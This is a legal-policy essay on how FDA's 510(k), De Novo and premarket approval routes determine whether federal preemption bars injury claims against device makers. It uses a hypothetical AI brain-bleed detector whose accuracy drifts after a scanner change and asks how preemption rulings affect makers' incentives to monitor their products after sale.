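# FDA authorization, barred injury claims and the safety incentives of clinical AI makers

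## How AI medical devices reach the market and how injured patients sue

In the United States, a company needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that carry more than slight risk. State law determines whether a patient injured by a device can collect money from its maker. Where federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, and the patient can lose a claim that state law would otherwise allow. The same rules govern AI devices, meaning FDA-regulated medical devices, either software alone or hardware containing software, that use machine learning for a medical purpose.

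The bleed detector, a hypothetical product, is software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A hospital has used it for two years when it replaces its CT scanner with a different model. The new images look normal to a radiologist, but they differ slightly from the images on which the maker trained the software, and the software begins to catch fewer bleeds. Nobody notices, because neither the hospital nor the maker is comparing the software's flags with the radiologists' final readings. One night the software misses a bleed. The scan waits for hours in the ordinary queue, and the patient survives with a permanent disability.

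Accuracy fell because the incoming data changed, while the code stayed the same as on the day the hospital installed it. This is drift, a change over time in a model's accuracy, or in the data it receives, after it goes into use. Sreekumar and Horton explain in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* that performance can degrade as inputs move away from the training data, and that hospitals differ even in small details, such as how a laboratory stains its tissue slides.

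The patient might sue the hospital for changing the scanner without rechecking the software, or might sue the radiologist or the maker. Unlike the other two, the maker may be able to argue that federal law bars the claim because FDA let the product onto the market.

That defense raises the legal question of which claims against the maker federal law bars. It also raises the practical question of whether barring those claims leads makers to watch their products less closely after sale, and so to miss the kind of slow decline that hurt this patient. The legal question needs to be answered first because nearly all AI devices reached the market by a route on which the federal bar usually fails.

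### What FDA asks for before sale

How FDA authorized the bleed detector may matter more to the claim against its maker than anything that happened in the hospital.

FDA has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and put each into one of three classes based on risk, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I holds the simplest products. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a Supreme Court case about a heart catheter, gives elastic bandages and examination gloves as examples. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes. Class III, which includes replacement heart valves, is for devices that sustain life, matter greatly in preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

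Makers face more requirements as the device class rises. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists the "general controls" that apply to nearly every device. Makers must register, follow good manufacturing practice, label the product properly and file adverse event reports with FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which FDA sets for a particular type of device. These can include performance standards, special labeling, data required before sale, or surveillance afterwards. For software like the bleed detector, a special control might require tests on images from several scanner models. Class III devices need the general controls and premarket approval.

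Three routes to market matter here, and each asks the maker to prove something different.

The most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must supply data showing that the device is safe and effective and must show that it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) file can therefore contain performance data, but FDA mainly looks at how the device compares with an older one. The predicate may itself have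 come through 510(k), and a chain of such comparisons can end at a product from before 1976 that FDA never reviewed before sale.

Nobody seems to have planned for 510(k) to become the main route to market. James O'Reilly, the junior member of the industry team that negotiated the 1976 device law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that the negotiators meant 510(k)'s substantial equivalence test to be a temporary measure. They expected most devices to enter the market through decisions about which class they belonged in, but the budget for that work fell short. In 2005, according to the figures in *Riegel*, FDA authorized 3,148 devices of all kinds through 510(k) and approved 32 through its strictest route.

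De Novo classification is for a new type of device that has no predicate. Federal law automatically puts such a device in Class III, regardless of its risk. Its maker can ask FDA to move it to a lower class by showing that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For example, the first software to flag brain bleeds could have used De Novo, but later competitors would have been ineligible because a predicate would already have existed.

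Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. The application typically runs to several volumes and covers all known studies, the device's components and principles of operation, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours. FDA weighs probable benefit against probable risk, so it can approve a very risky device for patients with few alternatives. After approval, the maker needs FDA's agreement to change the design, manufacturing process or label in a way that affects safety or effectiveness.

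Legally, FDA *clears* a device through 510(k), *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a PMA application. "Authorized" covers all three, though people commonly call them all "FDA approval".

### What the patient would have to prove

State tort law, made largely by judges, lets injured people sue for money. For defective products, it recognizes three grounds for suing: manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn.

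A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a bad weld in one pacemaker out of a thousand. This category fits software poorly because every copy is normally identical, so the patient would need to show something like a corrupted installation. A design defect is a fault in the design that every unit shares. The patient could argue that the maker should have trained the bleed detector on images from more scanners, or built in an alarm for images that stop resembling the training data. A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the maker told its users, and the patient would argue that the maker should have told hospitals to retest the software after changing a scanner. This looks like the most natural claim on these facts, though the maker will reply that hospitals should already know to retest.

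The patient can often frame the same complaint as negligence or as strict liability. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the maker was careless, for instance that it tested on fewer scanners than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, the maker pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the maker took every reasonable care. The two differ most for manufacturing defects. For designs and warnings, courts in many states ask whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonably available, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry.

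Under either theory, the prospect of paying damages gives a maker a reason to prevent harm, because any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids saves the company money.

### Preemption, and why Congress wrote it into device law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. The doctrine comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption is express when the words of a federal statute displace state law. Without such words, courts can find implied preemption where a company cannot obey state and federal law at the same time, or where the state rule would obstruct what Congress set out to do. They can also infer that Congress meant to occupy a whole field of regulation, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they have often declined to do so for the products FDA oversees.

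One patient's lawsuit can arguably conflict with a federal statute, because a jury that holds the maker liable for its label applies a state rule that required a different label. FDA may have reviewed the label the maker used.

FDA's governing statute had no express preemption clause for any product until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Before then, under the 1938 law, FDA could act against a device only after it was offered for sale, and only if it was "adulterated" (unsterile, for example) or "misbranded", according to a budget office memo to President Ford in the White House's *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (1976). The agency also had to go to court. It spent five years and about half a million dollars getting rid of the Relaxicisor, a weight-loss machine that sent shocks through the muscles, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical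 Device Amendments of 1975* (1975). The same document includes testimony from an army hospital doctor that the rules allowed him to make an intrauterine contraceptive out of a paperclip.

Meanwhile devices had become much more dangerous. A government committee under the cardiologist Theodore Cooper searched the medical literature and in 1970 reported some 10,000 device injuries over ten years. The Senate committee put the deaths among them at 731; O'Reilly, citing the House report, gives 751. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths. In 1973 General Electric pacemakers failed, which alarmed the Florida constituents of Paul Rogers, the congressman whose subcommittee handled health bills.

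The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974, did more than any other product to move Congress to pass a device law. By the middle of 1975 the House committee had linked it to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, and by early 1976 women had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the head of FDA, said a device law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. The claims eventually numbered more than 200,000, according to *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026). The company went bankrupt, and most victims received between about $750 and $2,000.

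In 1970 California began to require its own approval of every new medical device, and it also inspected factories. By 1976 at least 13 states had device rules of some kind. According to Louisiana State University (LSU), manufacturers complained that they could not operate efficiently under differing state regulations. Congress responded with a clause, now 21 U.S.C. § 360k(a), that bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Thomason and colleagues, who want a similar clause for medical AI, write that makers often faced conflicting demands from different states. That may well be right, but they describe only California's rules in any detail.

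The clause was certainly aimed at state regulators, but whether Congress also meant it to stop injured patients from suing is much less clear. Sreekumar and Horton think it did, and describe the clause as a way both to replace state regulation and to "curtail excess tort claims". Many people concluded from the Dalkon Shield that lawsuits protected patients too little, and O'Reilly calls the tort remedy lengthy, uncertain, costly and backward-looking. These complaints are a good reason to add federal review before sale, but not obviously a reason to take the lawsuits away.

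Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued the opposite in her *Riegel* dissent. Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield suits, she wrote, and gave no sign of wanting to end them. She also noted that Congress had required federal review of new drugs since 1938 without any preemption clause, and patients had continued to sue drug makers. Devices were different in 1976, she argued, because states such as California had their own approval systems, which could conflict with a federal one. The papers sent to President Ford fit this reading. The budget office's memo covers preemption in a single line, sixth in a list of eleven general provisions, and does not mention injury suits. Even Thomason and colleagues accept that the clause does not explicitly preempt state tort law.

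Ginsburg's account is stronger on the history alone. But courts begin with the text, which forbids certain state "requirements", and a judge can read that word to cover much more than California's approval system.

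## What the federal preemption clause bars for approved and for 510(k)-cleared devices

Under the preemption clause, 21 U.S.C. § 360k(a), no state may "establish or continue in effect" a medical device requirement that meets two conditions. First, the requirement is "different from, or in addition to," one that federal device law applies to the same device. Second, it relates to the device's safety or effectiveness, or to another matter that a federal requirement for the device covers. Injury suits are nearly always about safety, so the second condition rarely determines whether a claim is barred.

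The clause therefore calls for a two-step test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Riegel*. A court first asks whether the federal government has established requirements that apply to the particular device. If it has, the court asks whether the patient's claim would hold the maker to a state requirement that differs from the federal ones or adds to them. The clause bars the claim only if both answers are yes.

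FDA's regulation interpreting the clause, 21 CFR § 808.1(d), limits preemption to cases where the agency has issued "specific counterpart regulations" or where there are "other specific requirements applicable to a particular device". The statute does not contain the word "specific", and the Supreme Court justices split over it in their first case on device preemption.

### Devices that FDA cleared

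That case was the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). In October 1982 Medtronic told FDA it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical pulse to the heart. By the end of November FDA had found the lead substantially equivalent to older ones. FDA warned Medtronic in a letter that this finding was not official approval and that suggesting otherwise to customers would break the law.

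Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued in Florida, alleging that Medtronic had designed and made the lead carelessly and had known of earlier failures without warning anyone.

Pacemakers were Class III devices, which normally need premarket approval. But Congress had let new Class III devices skip that review if they matched a device sold before 1976. According to a 1983 House report, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices had entered the market this way. Whether the clause protects a device's maker therefore depends on the device's route to market, not its class.

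FDA had found the lead equivalent to an older device and could take it off the market if Medtronic changed the design. Medtronic argued, plausibly, that this amounted to a federal requirement to keep the design as it was.

The Supreme Court thought this exaggerated what FDA had done. In the 1980s, FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) file, compared with 1,200 on a PMA application. FDA had compared the lead with older leads, so if those were dangerous, the new one might be too. It had not required the lead to take "any particular form for any particular reason". Congress had created the exemption so that newcomers could compete on equal terms with makers of pre-1976 devices. Those makers could already be sued over their designs, so the newcomers could be too.

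The claims about warnings and manufacturing were harder to decide, because FDA's general controls cover both. Labels must give directions and relevant hazards, and the rules on good manufacturing practice, then less than ten pages long, required makers to keep staff "clean, healthy, and suitably attired". The majority held that such rules were too generic to displace state law, because the government had not weighed the competing considerations on a particular question, reached a clear answer and imposed it on makers through a specific mandate. The majority also reasoned that the duty to take care binds manufacturers of all products, so Florida had not imposed it "with respect to" medical devices.

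All nine justices let the design claim proceed. The vote on the manufacturing and warning claims was 5 to 4, according to the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four, saw no basis for adding the word "specific" to a statute that says "any requirement". In her view, FDA's extensive labeling rules, which applied to the pacemaker, barred a claim that would require any further warning.

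Justice Stephen Breyer cast the fifth vote for the patient, but he agreed with O'Connor that a jury's verdict could impose a "requirement". He imagined a federal rule that a hearing aid must contain a two-inch wire. If that rule barred a state agency from demanding a one-inch wire, he reasoned, it should also bar a state jury from finding the longer wire negligent. Breyer sided with Lohr because he found the statute highly ambiguous and thought FDA's regulation was a reasonable way to fill the gap. The result on warnings therefore depended on his respect for FDA's reading, but the result on design did not, because O'Connor's group reached it without using the regulation.

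In a later case, an injury claim over a cleared device reached a jury under *Lohr*. C. R. Bard made the G2 filter, which sits in the body's largest vein and catches blood clots before they reach the lungs. FDA had moved such filters from Class III to Class II in 2000, with three special controls, and it cleared the G2 in 2005. Sherr-Una Booker received one in 2007. Years later it broke and pierced the vein, and surgeons had to leave a fragment inside her.

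Booker's case was one of more than 3,000 injury cases over Bard's filters before a single judge in the federal District of Arizona. Bard asked the judge to throw out the state-law claims as preempted, and the judge refused. The jury found for Bard on design and on strict-liability failure to warn, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *In re Bard IVC Filters Product Liability Litigation* (2021). The jury found for Booker on negligent failure to warn and awarded her $1.6 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages.

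Bard appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which held in *Booker v. C.R. Bard, Inc* (2020) that Bard's preemption argument failed the first step of the test. The plaintiff, Booker, said Bard should have warned of the risks of the G2's particular design. FDA had set no requirements for that design or for how to label a device designed that way, and the three special controls did not change this. MassDevice's *Federal appeals court rejects preemption argument from BD's Bard* quotes the judges as stressing that the problem for Bard was "not simply that the FDA did not prohibit" extra warnings, but that there was no federal requirement on the subject for the state duty to differ from.

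Bexis (2020), a blogger who writes for lawyers defending drug and device makers, sharply criticized the result but did not accuse the judges of misapplying precedent, describing the court as "bound by *Lohr*". Bexis also noted that the design claims were the key ones and that Bard won those before the jury. Booker's claims survived preemption and went to trial, where she lost most of them.

Federal law can still preempt some claims about a cleared device. Tampons are cleared Class II devices, and an FDA regulation specific to them specifies what their labels must say about toxic shock syndrome. Several courts have barred claims that would require different toxic shock warnings, according to *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption*, a post by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device makers. But in 2025 a federal court in California rejected the preemption defense in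 a customer's suit over lead in tampons, because the regulation does not address lead. The first step of the test therefore depends on the claim as well as the device, so a special control written for one type of AI device could affect some suits over it.

### Devices that FDA approved

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery. The label said not to use it in arteries as hardened as his or inflate it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

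On those facts Medtronic might well have won at trial. It never had to defend the design or the label on the merits, because FDA had approved the catheter through a PMA in 1994 and approved changes to its label in the next two years. The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic 8 to 1 in 2008. The Court's reasoning did not depend on the doctor's departures from the label, so a patient whose doctor had followed every instruction would also have lost.

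At the first step, Justice Antonin Scalia found that premarket approval had the features *Lohr* had found missing in 510(k) clearance. FDA reviews the individual device for safety. After approval, the maker must build the device with almost no deviation from the application, because FDA has found that this version is reasonably safe and effective. The approved design and label were therefore federal requirements for the catheter.

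At the second step, Scalia held that New York's ordinary law of negligence and strict liability imposes "requirements". Five justices, counting Breyer, had already said so in *Lohr*, and the Court had read the same word that way in statutes on cigarettes and pesticides. He reasoned that a tort judgment means the defendant broke a legal duty, and that the threat of damages pushes companies to change their conduct. A jury that demanded a safer but less effective catheter than the one FDA approved would upset FDA's decision as much as a state regulator would. Scalia added that juries are worse placed than regulators to weigh a device's risks against its benefits, since they see the injured patient but not the patients the device helped.

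The Riegels also relied on *Lohr*'s second reason, that general duties of care do not apply "with respect to" devices. The Court rejected this argument because New York was keeping its general duties in force with respect to this catheter. *Lohr*'s protection for patients has since rested on the first step, whether there is a device-specific federal requirement on the point in dispute. If a court finds one, the patient can no longer reply that state tort law is too general to conflict with it.

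Justice Ginsburg also wrote in her dissent that the review of new drugs was at least as rigorous as a PMA, yet patients could still sue over drugs. She added that without preemption, makers of approved devices could still defeat a suit by showing an actual conflict with FDA's decision, and in most states they could offer the approval to the jury as evidence of due care. She quoted a former chief counsel of FDA, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems, and that preemption would remove "a significant layer of consumer protection". By 2008 FDA had reversed its position and was supporting Medtronic.

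Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the main opinion in *Lohr*, probably cast the most telling vote. He agreed with Ginsburg about what Congress had intended in 1976 but voted against the patient because the words of the clause covered more than Congress had foreseen. He added that Scalia's argument about juries and unseen patients was the Court's own policy argument, not one that Congress had made.

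Ginsburg wrote in a footnote that the decision left open the case of a device whose defect "comes to light only after the device receives premarket approval". This gap is important for AI devices because drift happens after approval.

### New evidence after approval

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the gap in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a weedkiller case it decided 7 to 2 on June 25, 2026. John Durnell, a Missouri man, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed a cancer of the blood. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must approve pesticide labels, had approved the label without one.

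The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the device clause "nearly identical" and wrote that "*Riegel* is dispositive here". EPA reviews a pesticide's label for safety, and the company must then use the approved label until EPA approves or orders a change. Missouri law would have required a different label, so the pesticide statute barred the claim.

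Durnell had two arguments that patients also make about devices. One was that Missouri law required nothing new, since federal law already forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality" and that EPA's decision about the label at issue was what counted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, accepted Durnell's argument. She pointed out that EPA had once fined Monsanto over a Roundup label soon after approving it, because the label did not warn that the product could leak. She reasoned that if the agency could treat its own approval as fallible, approval could not settle what federal law required.

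Durnell also argued that evidence of harm can appear after approval and that an agency may be slow to react. The majority answered that companies must report new evidence of harm, that EPA can demand more data or a new label, and that anyone can petition EPA and challenge its answer in court. Until EPA acts, the approval remains in force. The Supreme Court cited *Riegel*, where FDA's power to withdraw an approval in light of new data had not stopped that approval from barring the Riegels' claims.

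This is a considerable gain for makers of approved devices. Seven justices, including two of the Court's three liberals, endorsed *Riegel*, and neither dissenter attacked it. Jackson distinguished it on the ground that the pesticide law, unlike the device law, says that registration is no defense to a charge of breaking that law. She accepted that FDA's approval of a device label "might well" create labeling requirements. Lawyers at Reed Smith read the decision as barring claims that a maker should have changed its warnings in light of new information. They also think it bars many of the parallel claims that lower courts have allowed, but the majority did not decide what a parallel claim against a device maker must contain.

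A patient could still try to distinguish *Durnell* on its facts. EPA had reviewed whether Roundup's active ingredient causes cancer in 1991, 1993, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and Kavanaugh relied in part on its "specific determination" that the label needed no cancer warning. FDA may never have considered how a new scanner at a hospital would affect a given piece of software. The distinction is fair but would probably fail, because the majority relied mainly on the duty to use the approved label, which applies whether or not the agency considered the particular danger. Kavanaugh also wrote that even if Monsanto had been free to include the warning on its own, a state rule requiring it would still have added to federal law.

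*Durnell* helps makers of cleared devices much less. The majority never mentioned *Lohr* and had no reason to, since EPA had reviewed the safety of the product and its label. The opinion also ties preemption to what the agency had examined, a distinction that resembles the one between *Lohr* and *Riegel*. In an earlier pesticide case, the Court had let farmers sue over a label that overstated how well a product worked. Kavanaugh explained that EPA had not reviewed whether the product worked, whereas it does review safety. The device clause also refers to federal requirements applicable "to the device", a phrase *Lohr* relied on when it dismissed FDA's general rules, and the pesticide clause has no equivalent.

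Patients with cleared devices might even be able to use *Durnell*. If a federal duty to label products properly is too general to save a patient's claim from preemption, it is awkward to argue that FDA's general labeling rules are specific enough to preempt one.

### Whether *Lohr* will last

Defense lawyers have wanted to get rid of *Lohr* for years, and they think the reasons behind it no longer hold. Bexis (2024) lists several arguments. The 1996 majority started from a presumption that Congress does not lightly displace state law, and the Court has since repudiated that presumption. The pacemaker lead in *Lohr* went through a form of clearance that no longer exists. In 1990 Congress changed the system and tied special controls to a "reasonable assurance" of safety. Gorsuch has written an opinion questioning *Lohr*. Bexis also cites *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 decision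 that was not about devices.

*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now adopt the reading they "would have reached if no agency were involved", as quoted in FDLI's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The *Lohr* majority had said that FDA's regulation "substantially informed" its reading of the preemption clause, citing *Chevron* in support. Reed Smith's *Time to Chuck Lohr Out the Window and Start Over with Riegel* argues that courts should now return to the text of the clause alone. The firm says that modern 510(k) clearance does impose requirements on the individual device under that text.

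*Loper Bright* does not threaten *Riegel* in the same way. In July 2025, a federal judge in Missouri found *Riegel* unaffected in a suit over an approved heart pump. *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense* (Cooper, Hogan and Blair, 2025) explains that Scalia had said in *Riegel* that the statute was clear enough without FDA's view, and that part of FDA's regulation added nothing "but confusion". Plaintiffs have also used *Loper Bright* to argue against preemption in other product cases and have lost every time, according to Reed Smith's *Plaintiffs Go 0-2 with High-Profile Loper Bright Arguments*. The post ends with a wish that some defendant would use *Loper Bright* to challenge *Lohr*.

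The case against *Lohr* is weakest on design claims. O'Connor and the three justices who joined her concluded that 510(k) review "places no 'requirements' on a device" without relying on the presumption or the regulation, so rejecting both would not undermine their conclusion.

The attack is stronger on warnings and manufacturing, where the patient won by one vote and Breyer cited the regulation as a reason for his. Without the regulation, a court might adopt O'Connor's view that FDA's general labeling rules are requirements like any other. But a court might well hesitate to go that far, because those rules apply to nearly every device on the market and, on her reading, could bar failure-to-warn claims over products that FDA has hardly looked at, such as elastic bandages.

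The regulation may also survive. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must still respect an agency's decision where Congress has delegated the matter to it. Congress gave FDA general power to issue regulations under the device law and specific power to exempt state requirements from preemption, which the majority in *Lohr* treated as giving FDA a unique role. In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court rejected a *Loper Bright* challenge to EPA's labeling rules on similar grounds, because the pesticide law authorizes EPA to make regulations. The comparison is imperfect because EPA's rules governed labels, while FDA's regulation interprets the preemption clause itself, and judges are now less willing to leave statutory interpretation to agencies.

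The best argument against *Lohr* may be that clearance has changed, because that argument does not require the justices to have erred in 1996. FDA cleared Lohr's pacemaker lead in 1982, and a maker today may have to submit performance data and meet special controls that did not exist then. Still, Congress changed the process in 1990, before *Lohr* was decided, and in 2008 the Court repeated that 510(k) review is about equivalence and a PMA is about safety. That remark is not binding, because the 2008 case did not involve 510(k) clearance, but it gives little sign that the justices thought the distinction was outdated.

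It is also not obvious that five justices would vote to overrule *Lohr*. Gorsuch, despite his doubts, joined a dissent in *Durnell* that quotes *Lohr* with approval on parallel claims. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only member of O'Connor's group still on the Court, joined the *Durnell* majority but wrote separately to question whether an agency's action can displace state law at all. He observed that the Constitution makes "Laws" supreme and that agencies do not pass laws. That reasoning would endanger the protection that FDA approval gives under *Riegel* long before it helped the maker of a cleared device.

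Only the Supreme Court can overrule *Lohr*, which binds every other court in the country. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. The law firm Reed Smith concedes that *Lohr* still governs, even though it calls the decision's reading of the clause "improper". Until the Court overrules *Lohr*, the firm's lawyers write, makers of cleared devices generally have only implied preemption to rely on, and an argument built on *Durnell* would have to challenge *Lohr* directly.

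### The bleed detector under each route

Suppose FDA had approved the bleed detector through a PMA. Its design and label would then be federal requirements, which satisfies the first step. The patient says the maker should have trained the software on images from more scanners or built in an alarm for unfamiliar images, but either change would make the design different from the one FDA approved. The patient also says the maker should have told hospitals to retest the software after changing a scanner, which would add to the approved label. The clause bars all of these claims. The hospital bought its new scanner two years after approval, but that matters only if a court accepts the narrow reading of *Durnell*. The patient could still sue if the maker had broken a federal rule, for example by shipping a version that FDA had not approved.

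If FDA had instead cleared the same software, with the same label, as substantially equivalent to an earlier bleed detector, the clearance would set no requirement for the design under *Lohr*. FDA's general labeling rules would be too generic to count as one. The test would end at its first step and the clause would bar nothing, unless a special control for this type of software addressed the point in dispute, as the tampon rule addresses toxic shock. The patient could take the design and warning claims to a jury, but might lose, as Booker did on most of her claims.

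If the Supreme Court overruled *Lohr*, which claims survived for the cleared version would depend on the rule that replaced it. Under O'Connor's reading, the patient would keep the design claim but lose the claim that the maker should have told hospitals to retest. The patient could lose both under Reed Smith's reading, in which clearance itself imposes requirements on the device.

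## Whether De Novo devices are shielded

If the bleed detector had been the first product of its kind, its maker would probably have used the De Novo route. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the preemption clause protects a device that reached the market that way. It could not have decided this in *Lohr*, because Congress created the route a year later, in 1997.

Whether De Novo devices are shielded matters for more than the few AI devices that have come through De Novo. When FDA grants a De Novo request for a Class II device, it writes special controls for the new type, and later makers of that type must meet them too. Those makers can use the "less burdensome 510(k) process", as FDA (2026) explained in an order on a device called the Phagenyx System. One De Novo grant for software that flags brain bleeds would therefore set rules for every cleared competitor. If special controls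 can bar injury claims, those competitors can also use that argument, and they would not need *Lohr* overruled, because it concerned FDA's general rules.

### The glucose monitor that gave no alarm

Katelyn Dickson, a 29-year-old with Type 1 diabetes, was driving in October 2022 when her blood sugar dropped. She hit a concrete driveway and culvert at 65 miles an hour, with a small child in the car. She was wearing a Dexcom G6, a sensor patch that measures glucose continuously and is supposed to warn the user of dangerous levels. According to her complaint, it gave no warning. Emergency workers measured her glucose at 53 milligrams per deciliter, just within the severely low range.

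FDA granted Dexcom's De Novo request for the G6 in March 2018. Dickson sued under Louisiana law over the monitor's design and warnings. Dexcom had a factual defense, since Dickson was pregnant and Dexcom had warned pregnant women in the user guide not to use the G6. (The doctor who recommended it to her had received more than $145,000 from Dexcom over four years.) The judge dismissed the case on preemption without reaching that defense. Tauber, a defense lawyer, welcomed the July 2024 decision as the first ruling that federal law preempts injury claims about a De Novo device.

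That ruling, *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, depended on the special controls in 21 C.F.R. § 862.1355. FDA wrote these detailed controls for "integrated continuous glucose monitoring systems", the generic type it created for the G6. The maker must run clinical studies that meet set performance requirements, and must have a strategy for sending readings securely and reliably to other devices. The label must include accuracy for each of five ranges of blood glucose, how often the data have gaps, and how often alerts are true, false or missed.

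At the first step of the test, the judge found that these were federal requirements for this device because they governed this type of monitor in particular and the G6's classification depended on them. FDA had said that a device must comply with them to avoid being placed automatically in Class III.

At the second step, the judge noted that Dickson did not accuse Dexcom of breaking any FDA rule. She said the design and the label were inadequate even though they complied, so her claims would have added to the federal requirements. This step is the weaker part of the ruling, because the judge supported it with appeals court decisions about devices that had premarket approval, where FDA fixes the whole design. He did not ask which special control, if any, dealt with the fault Dickson alleged.

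Her warning claim lasted a little longer. Dickson argued that Dexcom could have strengthened the label as new information came in. She pointed to FDA's "Changes Being Effected" rules, which let some makers add a warning on their own initiative. Dexcom replied that the only devices these rules cover are those with premarket approval. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that Dexcom had some similar way to change its label, and gave Dickson 28 days to find evidence that would have justified a change. So far she had offered only a count of reported injuries, which rose from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023.

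In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana dismissed the amended claim for good. The judge now agreed that the rule did not apply to De Novo devices. Dickson suggested that Dexcom could have filed a new 510(k) notice to change the label. The judge answered that she had not alleged any change to the G6 before her accident, but this did not address her complaint that Dexcom should have made one. Dexcom therefore benefited from precedents about approved devices, even though Dickson lost an argument because the G6 was not one.

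Tauber still objected that the judge had left open the possibility that better evidence could have saved the claim. He argued that no evidence could have, because even where the rule applies, it allows a maker to add a warning but does not require it to, so a state law requiring the warning would add to federal law. The majority in *Durnell* has since reasoned in much the same way about pesticide labels, which seems to strengthen Tauber's argument.

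The judge's treatment of Dickson's evidence may matter more for drift. She had attached articles that analyzed adverse event reports on glucose monitors. One came out after her accident. Another, based on reports from 2019, found that readings could be grossly inaccurate, but its author said this did not show that Dexcom's monitors were worse than other brands. He also warned that a count of reports means little without knowing how many people use the device. Applying a standard from drug cases, the judge held that adverse event reports do not count as new information without an analysis of what caused the events. He also wrote that it is not enough to say the maker should have done more studies.

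Under that standard, a patient hurt by the bleed detector would have to show that somebody had already measured the decline in accuracy, and nobody had. A maker that never compares its software's flags with the radiologists' final readings produces no evidence for such a patient to cite. The standard would therefore give makers a reason not to make that comparison, although this part of the ruling was a fallback and binds no other court.

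### Rulings before and after *Dickson*

Two federal trial courts had considered De Novo devices before 2024. Both declined to find preemption, but neither held that preemption can never apply to such devices.

*Tuttle v. Dexcom*, decided in Georgia in May 2021, was also about the G6. The judge pointed out that the Supreme Court had never limited preemption to approved devices, and that some lower courts had found that other routes to market also impose federal requirements. But FDA had not yet published the special controls for glucose monitors in its regulations, so the judge could not tell whether they amounted to requirements. FDA published them in February 2022, nearly four years after it authorized the G6.

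In March 2023, a court in New York ruled against the maker in *Desch v. Merz North America*. Ringel and Kenneally (2023), in *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process*, report that the company relied on the heightened review its device had received, but the judge based the decision on the special controls, finding only "important but generic concerns about device regulation generally". The Ninth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about the controls for Bard's blood clot filters, which addressed risks such as infection that many devices share. Ringel and Kenneally, who are defense lawyers, conclude that De Novo classification can lead to preemption but does not do so automatically.

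That seems right, and it makes the early cases easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. The G6's controls were detailed, those in *Desch* were generic, and those in *Tuttle* had not yet been published. In each case the judge cared much more about what FDA had required of the device than about the regulatory route it had taken.

If so, the argument should work for cleared devices too, and a Utah court accepted a version of it in 2019. *Kelsey v. Alcon Laboratories* concerned contact lenses that FDA had cleared through 510(k). According to Tauber, the court held that special controls preempted claims of defective design and manufacture, but the judge in *Dickson* describes the case as being about FDA guidance on how to label the lenses. The difference matters because guidance is often only advice. In 2015 a federal court in Ohio found no preemption in *Thompson v. DePuy Orthopaedics*,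 where FDA's documents offered suggestions and did not "mandate any particular language or warning".

*Kelsey* could matter more for AI than *Dickson* does, because nearly all AI devices are cleared. Some older rulings are similar. Bexis noted in 2008 that courts had already given preemptive effect to FDA's specific rules on latex gloves and contact lens care products, as they had for tampons. But these are exceptions. Tauber, who thinks *Lohr* was out of date on the day it was decided, concedes that the overwhelming majority of lower courts have read it to rule out preemption for devices without premarket approval.

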